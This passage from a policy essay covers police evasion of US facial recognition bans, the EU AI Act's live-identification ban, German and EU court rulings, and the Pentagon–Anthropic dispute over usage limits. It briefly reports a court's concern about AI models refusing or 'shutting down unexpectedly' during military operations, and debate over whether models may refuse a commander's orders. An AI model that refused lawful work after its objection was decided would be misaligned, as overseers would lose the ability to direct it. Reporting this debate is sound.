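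The proposal had not come back by spring 2026. That August the city, under new mayor Helena Moreno, decided not to apply for a federal grant that would have paid for police technology in return for help with deportations. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, notes that New Orleans was short of money at the time.

The limit stayed in law even though the police chief wanted the tool and could point to captured fugitives, but police practice did not follow it. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained from the police department. In November 2025, seven months after the pause, officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde so that he could find suspects. On 5 November Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account".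 Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers, but the department dismissed them with a reading of the law as convenient as the one Calder's city attorney gave, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition.

Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigned against the network, but the emails are the department's own. They stop in November 2025, so they can't show whether officers continued after that.

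Lagarde also told NPR that he still sends the police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras see somebody they are looking for. According to the Metropolitan Crime Commission, the ordinance forbids officers to solicit alerts from outside providers, so tips they did not request would fall outside that ban. Ryan Calo, a law professor, called the arrangement a possible "shell game", in which private people do the watching and the constitutional limits on police never apply. Open-records laws also do not cover Project NOLA, so Wollenweber had to get its emails from the police.

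### Asking the next town's police

Most workarounds need no camera network. In 2020, Austin's council barred city employees from using face recognition or information obtained from it, except when the city manager approves its use in response to imminent danger. MacMillan found that detectives got round the ban by asking for searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who subscribed to Clearview. They asked at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024, and Leander sent results in at least seven other cases. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name around. "That's him! Thank you very much," an Austin officer replied to one set of photographs. The Austin department said nobody had authorised the practice and promised to investigate.

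San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five face recognition searches after the ban, and none returned a match. A department spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department. The public knows about the five because the police must report each year on their use of surveillance technology. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, suspects a larger practice that is harder to trace, in which officers send a suspect's picture around the region and wait for another agency to run it. The department calls this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but it happened at least once, in 2020, when a regional intelligence centre answered a police bulletin with a name that came from face recognition. The police said their own officers had already recognised the man.

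These breaches are real but small in number. Austin had 13 known searches in about 20 months, or around eight a year. Miami, a smaller city with no ban, ran 2,500 in four years, or more than 600 a year. Even if Austin's true number were ten times the known one, the ban would have prevented most of the searches that a department like Miami's would have run.

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six that officials interpreted as still allowing police some use of facial recognition. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government body runs. Councillor Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and called it "window dressing". The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought the department could use results from other agencies and from businesses, although an ACLU lawyer said the law contained no such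 exception.

A federal plan could make these gaps much wider. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security plans to give local police the software that immigration agents use. Pittsburgh's exemption seems to cover this software.

### How the bans differ

The design view predicts that well-designed bans last longer. EFF, which campaigns for such bans, compared 17 local ones in 2022, and *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the American defence lawyers' association NACDL, lists what many of them provide. These findings fit the prediction poorly when compared with what later happened to the bans.

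| City | Results from other agencies | Notable means of enforcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Covered, according to the police | Residents can sue and recover legal fees | Stands, with at least five breaches |
| Berkeley | Barred from any source; staff must log accidental receipt | Protection for whistleblowers | Stands |
| Austin | Barred, with emergency exceptions | City manager must approve exceptions | Stands, with at least 13 searches by a neighbour |
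| Pittsburgh | Allowed | Council must approve the city's own use | Stands |
| New Orleans (2020) | Barred if a city official knew of the search | Courts can exclude evidence | Reversed after 19 months |

New Orleans lost one of the stricter bans, while Pittsburgh has kept one of the loosest, perhaps because a police chief who can use other agencies' results has little reason to ask for repeal. A ban's survival may therefore indicate that it restricts police very little.

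The definitions in these bans matter more once officials try to avoid them. Boston's ordinance covers any automated process that "assists in identifying" a person from their face. That would defeat the argument that the detective does the recognising when software only returns a ranked list. Oakland's also covers software that uses a person's head or body to infer their location or associations, so it might apply to a search for a man with a limp, but it would not apply to a search of number plates.

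Portland, Oregon's 2020 ban has the widest coverage, applying to shops, restaurants and other private places open to the public as well as to the police. A rule like that might have stopped many of Project NOLA's cameras, which are mounted on bars. It also drew more opposition. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. Business groups asked for exceptions for banks, hotels and shops, and bankers wanted to give police face recognition evidence in robbery cases.

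The right to sue and the exclusion of evidence both depend on someone discovering the violation. Police rarely mention face searches in their reports, and matches seldom reach court because police treat them as leads, not proof. Prosecutors in most places don't have to disclose the searches. Minneapolis bars evidence gathered in breach of its ban, but a defendant who doesn't know about a search can't ask a judge to apply the rule. Telling defendants about face searches, as Maryland requires and as a New Jersey appeals court ordered in 2023, may do more to enforce a limit than heavier penalties. Oakland also makes enforcement easier by letting anyone sue over a violation without first proving that the software scanned their own face.

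Local politics explains at least as well as drafting why some bans have held and others have weakened. Minneapolis passed its ban 13 to 0, and voters in Portland, Maine, approved theirs, so repealing either would be politically risky for a councillor. In New Orleans in 2022, fear of crime outweighed the concerns behind the 2020 ban. By 2025 residents had begun to fear that immigration agents would use the city's cameras, and the proposal to loosen the rules failed.

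The same fear seems to have mattered in Milwaukee. In February 2026 more than 60 residents came to a hearing on the police department's proposed facial recognition policy, where commissioners learned that officers had kept using the software while the policy was still a draft (Wisconsin Examiner, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, 2026). The next day the department announced a moratorium in an email, partly reproduced in Brower's *The correct call* (2026), that read, "We understand the public concern, particularly in light of national circumstances." This supports the view that politics limits police use of the technology, but the limit is fragile. The chief could lift the moratorium alone, because state law lets the chief set department policy and the council can overrule the chief only with ten of its fifteen votes (FOX6 News, *Milwaukee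 Police Department facial recognition technology banned*).

### Solved cases and mistaken arrests

The police have a reasonable case that the software helps. Miami's 2,500 searches contributed to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. That is about one arrest for every 13 searches, though detectives would presumably have solved some of those cases anyway. Accuracy has improved across the industry in NIST's tests. The evidence on bias was mixed by 2022. Homeland Security testing found little difference across skin tone and gender, while the General Services Administration found that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

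Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans, with similar effects across races and genders. This is the most direct evidence for the police's side, and it deserves some weight. But cities passed most of the full bans in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic and the protests were also changing police work, and the cities that chose bans differ from those that didn't. The loss of the software therefore probably does not explain the whole difference.

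Police may give up facial recognition without any law if it plainly fails. In 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on a busy street. The ACLU obtained the system's logs, which showed many errors and no correct identifications from the police database, and the department admitted that it had stopped using the system months earlier.

By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over arrests that followed a false facial recognition match. Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* later reported a dozen or more dismissed cases. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes a woman named Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, though the suspect in the photograph was not pregnant. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the culprit and had been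 twelve miles away at the time of the crime.

Software produced the wrong name in these cases, but officers then ignored facts that anybody could have checked. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police must now find other evidence against a person before putting them in a photo line-up, and may not tell the witness that software suggested them. Seven states have a weaker rule, that a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest.

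The dozen known cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run nationwide or how many people went to jail or pleaded guilty without learning what led police to them. In Miami, only 7% of defendants were told that face recognition had played a part.

### What about twenty bans can show

Most of the 21 local bans were about four years old in May 2024. They had been in force for a combined total of roughly 80 years, with one known repeal. That is a little over 1% a year, well below the yearly chances of loosening in the model of ratchets and recoveries. With only one repeal, however, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 7% a year. Nine in ten bans would remain after ten years at a 1% rate, but fewer than half would at 7%.

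Even that range is too narrow, because the bans are not independent of one another. At least seven are in Massachusetts and four are around San Francisco Bay, where the same campaigners and similar voters produced them. A single state law could end a whole cluster at once.

Many of the bans have also not been tested against strong police demand, since a small-town force may never have wanted the software much. Where police or their allies clearly did want it, the bans have a poor record. Virginia replaced its ban, California let its limit expire, New Orleans reversed its ban and then broke the rules that replaced it, and officers in Austin and San Francisco asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Yet this list is biased towards failure, because outsiders usually learn that officers want a forbidden tool when they lobby for it or get caught using it. Cities where detectives wanted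 the software but obeyed the ban are likely to be missing from it.

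## The European Union's ban on live facial recognition and the role of courts

The European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. Austin's detectives got round their city's ban by emailing a suburb 30 miles away, but the EU ban covers almost the whole Union, so police there have no such neighbour to ask. No government can repeal it alone, either. But it forbids much less than Austin's ban does, and mostly doesn't stop detectives from using facial recognition to identify someone in recorded footage.

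### What the ban covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A police system falls under the ban only if it meets every part of the definition:

- It identifies people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A gate that checks a traveller against their own passport photograph is outside the ban, because it makes a one-to-one comparison.
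- It works remotely, which means without the person's active involvement and typically at a distance.
- It works in "real time". The definition includes short delays, so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes.
- It operates in a place open to an indefinite number of people, such as a street, a shop or a stadium, whoever owns the place and whether or not visitors need a ticket.
- Police, or somebody acting on their behalf, use it for law enforcement. A shop that scans customers for its own purposes has to comply with data protection law instead.

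The ban applies only to using live facial recognition. Most of the other prohibitions in Article 5 also stop companies from selling the forbidden product, but a European company may still sell live facial recognition systems, including to police forces abroad.

### The exceptions and their conditions

A national parliament may let its police use live identification for three purposes:

1. searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
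2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The 16 kinds of crime include murder, rape and armed robbery. If Calder were a city in the European Union and the pharmacy robber carried a gun, its police could in principle use live facial recognition to look for the robber at the railway station.

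Police could use live identification only if a national law authorised it and named the purposes and crimes it covers. They would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If approval was refused, they would have to stop and delete everything. They would also have to notify two regulators of each use, and the regulators would report yearly to the European Commission, which publishes totals.

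The ban is easier to sustain because live identification stays illegal until a country passes a law allowing it. In August 2025 the Czech police switched off a facial recognition system that they had run at Prague airport since 2018, because Czech law did not provide for it. The system was in daily use, so its shutdown is better evidence that legal limits can hold than a ban on something the police had never bought.

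By contrast, the German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police began live searches in the district around Frankfurt's main station for missing people, trafficking victims and suspected terrorists. Sweden's government has also prepared a law. An expert quoted in Biometric Update expected the rules to differ between countries, which may always choose stricter ones.

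The ban has two gaps apart from its exceptions. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU rules on policing, so the ban binds them only in part. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". In a 2020 case about phone records, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that governments could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security, because the law in question regulated phone companies. The drafters of the AI Act seem to have chosen their words to prevent a similar ruling. A camera network that also looks for robbers would still be covered by the Act, because its use would not be exclusively for national security.

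### Recorded footage

| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| If a government does nothing | Illegal | Not banned by the Act |
| Purposes | The three exceptions | Any search linked to a particular crime, threat or missing person |
| Approval | Before use, or a request within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to name an unknown suspect |
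| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027, or August 2030 for systems that public bodies already had |

The exemption for first attempts to identify a suspect covers the most common police search. A Calder detective with a doorbell picture and no name would not need a judge's approval if verifiable facts tied the person in the picture to the robbery.

Live facial recognition reaches everybody who walks past a camera, while a search of recorded footage usually starts from one picture. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) therefore goes too far in asking, in its subtitle, whether the ban was "much ado about nothing". But police can film a demonstration on Saturday and search the film on Monday, so much depends on where "live" ends. The Commission's guidelines count a search as live unless the delay is so long that the person has probably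 left the scene. The guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains, and only the CJEU can settle the meaning.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reads the rules on recordings more strictly. Its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that police may search recordings only once their country has written the Act's conditions into national law. Police in France, Germany and the Netherlands ran such searches long before the Act and still do.

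### How Parliament's full ban became this text

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already had exceptions for finding victims and for cases of terrorism and serious crime. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed a position with wider exceptions for police. The European Parliament instead voted in June 2023 to ban live identification completely and to allow searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

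Parliament and the governments then had to agree on one text. Governments wanted to leave their police some freedom to use the technology, including software that predicts crime. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes Parliament weighing limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. After three days of negotiation in December 2023, Parliament gave up the full ban. In return it got the conditions on searches of recorded footage and prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed, such as a ban on building face databases by scraping the internet.

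Most American cities that banned facial recognition did so before their police strongly wanted it. European governments already knew which uses they wanted and negotiated for them while the law was still a draft, so it included from the start most of the exceptions that a pessimist would expect to be added later.

### Hungary and the Pride marches

Hungary tested the ban six weeks after it took effect. On 18 March 2025, the parliament, which Viktor Orbán's party controlled, passed a package of legislation within 24 hours and without public consultation. It required police to forbid assemblies that display homosexuality or gender change where children might see them, which in practice meant Pride marches. Anyone who attended a forbidden march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, a chronology of rule-of-law developments. The package also let police use facial recognition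 for every petty offence, including jaywalking.

Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025) explain in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* that Hungarian police send a still image to a forensic institute's database, which holds facial templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns the five closest matches, and an officer decides which, if any, is the suspect. Before the change, the institute's own staff ran the comparison. Now police can connect directly, apparently while a march is still going on.

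Hungary's best defence was that searching still images is not live identification. Simon and colleagues reply that a search which names a marcher within minutes counts as live, because the Act's definition includes short delays. Hungary might also have argued that a petty offence is not a crime, so fining people for one is not law enforcement under the Act. Simon and colleagues answer that Hungarian law treats these proceedings as criminal for data protection purposes, and that the CJEU considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label when deciding whether it is criminal. None of the Act's three exceptions covers a peaceful march.

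The legal case looks strong, but it is based on what the statute allows. Simon and colleagues, who work for campaign groups, had asked the police how they used the system in practice and did not expect a useful answer.

On 28 June 2025 more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest despite the police ban. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, puts the crowd at 200,000 to 300,000 and reports that people saw facial recognition vans there and at a later march in Pécs. In July the police said they would not pursue the Budapest marchers. Legal doubts may have contributed to that decision, although fining so many people would have been hard under any law.

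Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, called Hungary's plan illegal and told Euronews (2025) that it would be "the first big test" of the Act. The Commission replied that the plan's legality depended on whether police used the software live or afterwards, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. More than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. In September 2025 ECNL and its partners called for infringement proceedings, in which the Commission takes a government to the CJEU. A year after the law passed, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as "unchallenged".

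Other legal routes were no better. Fines under the Act became available only in August 2025, after the Budapest march, and each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Private parties can usually get a question to the CJEU only if a national court refers it. Hungary's Supreme Court considered the dispute over the march outside the CJEU's jurisdiction (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

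Voters did more than any regulator, giving Péter Magyar's party more than two thirds of the seats in parliament on 12 April 2026. Nine days later the CJEU held that the 2021 law on which the Pride ban relied violated EU law and, for the first time, the Union's founding values. The judgment concerned discrimination and free expression, not the AI Act (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). In June, in light of the ruling, prosecutors dropped their charges against Budapest's mayor and the organisers of the marches.

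Police allowed the 2026 march although the ban was still law. Czene (2026) reported that a lawyer for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected the police had changed their position because the government had changed. According to Brussels Signal (2026), the new interior minister had said that Pride "must be made possible" but that changing the assembly law was not an immediate priority.

On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, which probably leaves police without grounds to forbid a march. The power to use facial recognition for petty offences is in a different act. Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* noted in June that the biometric powers remained in force, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) does not mention them in its account of the October vote. The government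 meant no harm to Pride, but it had inherited a convenient power and repealing it was not urgent.

### The amendments of 2026

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices, and a longer set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that police use to profile people, weigh evidence or search recordings for faces. These systems remain legal if their makers and users test them, keep records and provide human oversight. The duties were to apply from August 2026.

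In July 2026 the Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, which delayed the duties for most high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027. The duties may not apply to systems already on the market by then unless somebody modifies them substantially, so companies have a reason to sell early. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance, a deadline already in the 2024 text.

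Supporters of the delay said the technical standards and official guidance were not ready. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, argues that the Union should have finished the guidance and funded the regulators. It blames industry and the German government for much of the pressure, especially for moving AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The campaigners did stop one Commission proposal, which would have dropped the public register entry for companies that decide their own product is not high-risk. However, the entry no longer has to give the company's reasons.

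Legislators left the existing bans in Article 5 unchanged and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They did so after users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people the previous winter.

A conditional duty is easier to postpone than a ban because it depends on other people's work. Suppose a duty cannot start until technical standards, guidance and a national supervisor are in place, and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the three are independent, all of them will be ready on time only about half the time, and any missing piece is a respectable reason for delay. A ban needs no such preparation. The bans had also been in force for seventeen months, so weakening them would have meant an open repeal.

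Yet the survival of Article 5 is weak evidence that a government will keep a limit on itself. The companies that lobbied hardest had little money at stake in live identification by police. Governments had little need to attack the ban because they could already use the exceptions, the national security exclusion and recorded footage. It may have lasted for the same reason as Pittsburgh's loose city ban. The new bans do not show whether a government will keep a limit on itself either, because they constrain the makers of image generators, not the state.

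The delay also undid part of the 2023 bargain. Parliament had accepted conditions in place of its strict rule on searches of recorded footage, and legislators postponed those conditions along with other duties. Data protection law still requires police to show that using biometric data is strictly necessary, but it has no equivalent of the 48-hour deadline for approval.

### The German ruling on police data analysis

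Courts can impose limits that legislatures have avoided, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did so for the kind of data analysis that most worries critics of AI surveillance. Police in Hesse had been using software from the American company Palantir since 2017. Their system, hessenDATA, combines files the police already hold, such as crime reports and records of past investigations, and searches them for connections between people. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet begun using it.

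On 16 February 2023 the court held both laws unconstitutional. Its reasoning answers the argument that an agency may do what it likes with data it has collected lawfully:

1. Germans have a constitutional right to decide how others use their personal data.
2. Collecting data intrudes on that right, and so does analysing it later, because software can produce knowledge about a person that none of the separate files contained.
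3. The intrusion grows with the amount and kind of data and with the freedom of the method. The court thought self-learning systems could be especially intrusive, partly because people may not be able to follow how they reach a result.
4. If a law allows broad analysis, police may use it only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data and the methods.

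The laws in Hesse and Hamburg let police use nearly any data and any method to prevent a long list of crimes, without having to point to a specific danger. The court found that the list set no real threshold, though most readers would have taken it for a serious restriction.

The court could reach the question because German citizens have standing to challenge a surveillance law if they show that its secret measures could plausibly affect them. They don't have to prove that police have searched for them. The American customers and activists who sued over NSA surveillance kept losing on standing because the evidence they needed was secret.

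The ruling did not end police use of the software. Hamburg lost a power it had not used, but the judges gave Hesse until the end of September to write a new law, with stricter conditions in the meantime. Hesse's parliament passed one that summer, so the police never had to switch hessenDATA off. North Rhine-Westphalia already had a Palantir system, and Bavaria, whose police had signed a contract with the company in 2022, began using one in 2024 under a new law. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract in March 2025, months before the state parliament authorised the analysis. The parliament passed the law in November, after the governing parties reached a deal that also covered extending a national park.

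By the end of 2025, four states had such software or had ordered it, up from three when the court ruled. The Society for Civil Rights, the group behind the original case, has brought further complaints, arguing that the newer laws are still too broad. The outcome fits Goldsmith's argument, since the power is now narrower, has a legal basis and is harder to challenge. The court never set out to forbid the tool, so this is not a defeat for it. But anyone who objected to the police linking their files at all is worse off than in 2022, because the judges have explained how to do it lawfully.

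### Phone records from 2014 to 2024

The CJEU has been in a longer dispute over data retention, the practice of making phone and internet companies keep records of all their customers in case the police need them later. The records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. After bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required companies to keep these records for six months to two years.

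| Year | Case | Where the Court drew the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Digital Rights Ireland* | Annulled the directive, which covered practically everybody without any link to crime |
| 2016 | *Tele2 Sverige* | National laws may not require blanket retention either, only targeted retention to fight serious crime |
| 2020 | *La Quadrature du Net* | Blanket retention is allowed for a limited time under a serious threat to national security, and retention of internet addresses is allowed to fight serious crime |
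| 2024 | *La Quadrature du Net*, on a French anti-piracy agency | Internet addresses may be kept to fight any offence, if companies store them so that they cannot reveal details of private life |

The Court relaxed its limits on data retention at every step after 2016. Governments had kept their laws or passed similar ones, national courts kept sending questions, and the governments argued each time that police could not work without the records. In 2024 the Full Court, which sits only for exceptional cases, accepted blanket retention of internet addresses to catch people who share films illegally. A pessimist could fairly conclude that the Court's limits only loosen over time.

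Another reading is that the Court began to distinguish between kinds of data. An internet address on its own reveals little, and for some online offences it may be the only lead. Call lists and location records reveal the most, and the Court still forbids blanket retention of them to fight crime, even serious crime. It confirmed this in 2022 when it ruled against Germany's retention law. So for the data that matter most for AI analysis, the limit has held for more than a decade since governments first wanted to exceed it.

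In 2021 France's highest administrative court refused the government's request to disregard the CJEU, but found that the terrorist threat was serious enough to justify blanket data retention. French governments have renewed the retention order by decree each year, and Denmark has a similar yearly system. A limited emergency exception has become close to a standing rule, and the government that wants the data decides on each renewal. The French court also let police obtain some of the stored records in ordinary criminal cases by ordering companies to preserve them quickly. The CJEU rejected that workaround a year later. In 2025 the Commission began preparing a new EU retention law.

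Courts are slow as well. The data retention directive was in place for eight years before the CJEU annulled it, and nearly five years passed between Hungary's 2021 law and the judgment against it. The first big march in Hungary took place only ten weeks after police gained their new facial recognition powers.

Police may lose nothing by breaking the limit, even after a court rules against them. Irish detectives used retained phone records to help convict the architect Graham Dwyer of murder in 2015. Dwyer challenged the Irish retention law, and in 2022 the CJEU held that EU law did not permit such blanket retention. The Irish courts still let prosecutors rely on the records, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2024.

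## Military and intelligence AI: limits set by policy and contract

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and no American statute forbids a weapon that picks its own targets. American limits come mostly from the Pentagon's own policy and from the terms on which companies sell it their models. The Pentagon can undo either kind of limit by itself, so neither binds it for long unless somebody imposes consequences for the change.

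### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

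Under the directive, a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, according to Kelley Sayler, an analyst who advises Congress. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites this explanation. Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are crossing an empty valley and releases twenty drones to hunt for tanks there for an hour. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the commander has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, which probably satisfies the rule. It would be much harder to defend releasing the same drones over a town for a month. A weapon is supposed to stay within the area and time its commander intended, but the directive sets no maximum for either.

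The rule's wording is flexible because a ship's defences against incoming missiles must fire faster than a person can approve each shot. But that flexibility makes the rule easy to reinterpret, because nobody has settled what "appropriate" means.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
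2. Before the military uses it in operations, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it, again with the vice chairman.

Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for "urgent military need". Everybody involved works for the Pentagon, so the process is a weak check on a weapon that the whole leadership wants, though it can catch one that part of the department thinks is unsafe.

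The definitions also let some weapons avoid the review. The directive exempts weapons that operate only semi-autonomously, meaning they attack only targets an operator has selected. If software proposes 200 targets in ten minutes and an operator approves them one by one, the operator has three seconds for each. On paper, the operator has selected every target, just as Calder's detective selected a face from the ranked list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

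### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has so far left the content of the directive to the Pentagon and asked for information about it. Three successive defence acts each added a duty:

- The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to explain why it did so.
- The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
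- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

The military could use a weapon for four weeks before Congress learned of the waiver. Extensions leave a bigger gap, because the committees might receive only the first notice if the deputy secretary waived a drone's review for six months and then kept extending the waiver for three years. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the yearly reports might also omit waivers from earlier years, and they want Congress to require notice of every extension.

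These duties may still be useful even though they don't prohibit anything. Congress added conditions to Section 702 only after learning how the FBI was using it, and a committee that knows about a waiver can hold a hearing or withhold funding.

The rest of the 2026 act mostly orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write policies. Its clearest prohibition on AI is based on where the technology comes from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon may not acquire or use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver. Intelligence agencies must also remove DeepSeek and set testing standards for common uses of AI, covering safety and lawfulness among other things. None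 of the provisions the research service describes would stop an agency from searching purchased location data with a language model.

The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to complete the first assessments of its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A program that helps forty analysts choose targets would not count, even though an error in it could do more harm than one in a chatbot that thousands use for email.

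President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 replaced Biden's safeguards for national security AI and gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Hegseth must then review the directive every year, partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The phrase could mean that weapons must stay under a commander's control, or that a model should not refuse a commander's order. The second reading would conflict with proposals for AI that refuses illegal orders.

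The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. If Hegseth has changed the directive, the defence committees were entitled to a briefing within 30 days, but that briefing need not be public.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The statutes leave officials considerable freedom in both areas, so the contract was stricter than the law.

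On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). His AI strategy from the same day included the line "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI.

A contract that allows any lawful use adds no limits beyond those in the statutes and the Constitution. The permitted uses may include analysing the location data that agencies buy. The equivalent in Calder would be a face recognition company that agreed to sell for any lawful use the day after the council repealed the ban.

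Anthropic refused to remove the two exclusions. In late February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that as far as the company knew, the exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. He also complained that the Pentagon was threatening to call Anthropic a security risk and, at the same time, to compel its cooperation under a law meant for essential suppliers.

Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. Formal designations under two laws followed in March. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract. The next supplier that considers refusing a Pentagon demand must therefore also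 weigh the risk of losing other customers.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction in March that temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. Lin called the government's position "really troubling", according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*.

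On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* describes evidence that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

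The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September and upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

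Katsas has a point about reliability. An army that builds its planning software around a model needs to know the model will respond in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could deal with that by testing the model, keeping a second supplier ready, or not buying the model. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier's insistence on a limit can be evidence that the supplier is dangerous, so any company that asks for similar terms risks being treated the same way.

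Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review that ruling, and observers expected the government to appeal Lin's decision.

Even Lin's ruling gives the two exclusions little protection, because it upholds Anthropic's right to criticise the government but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

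### What other suppliers accepted

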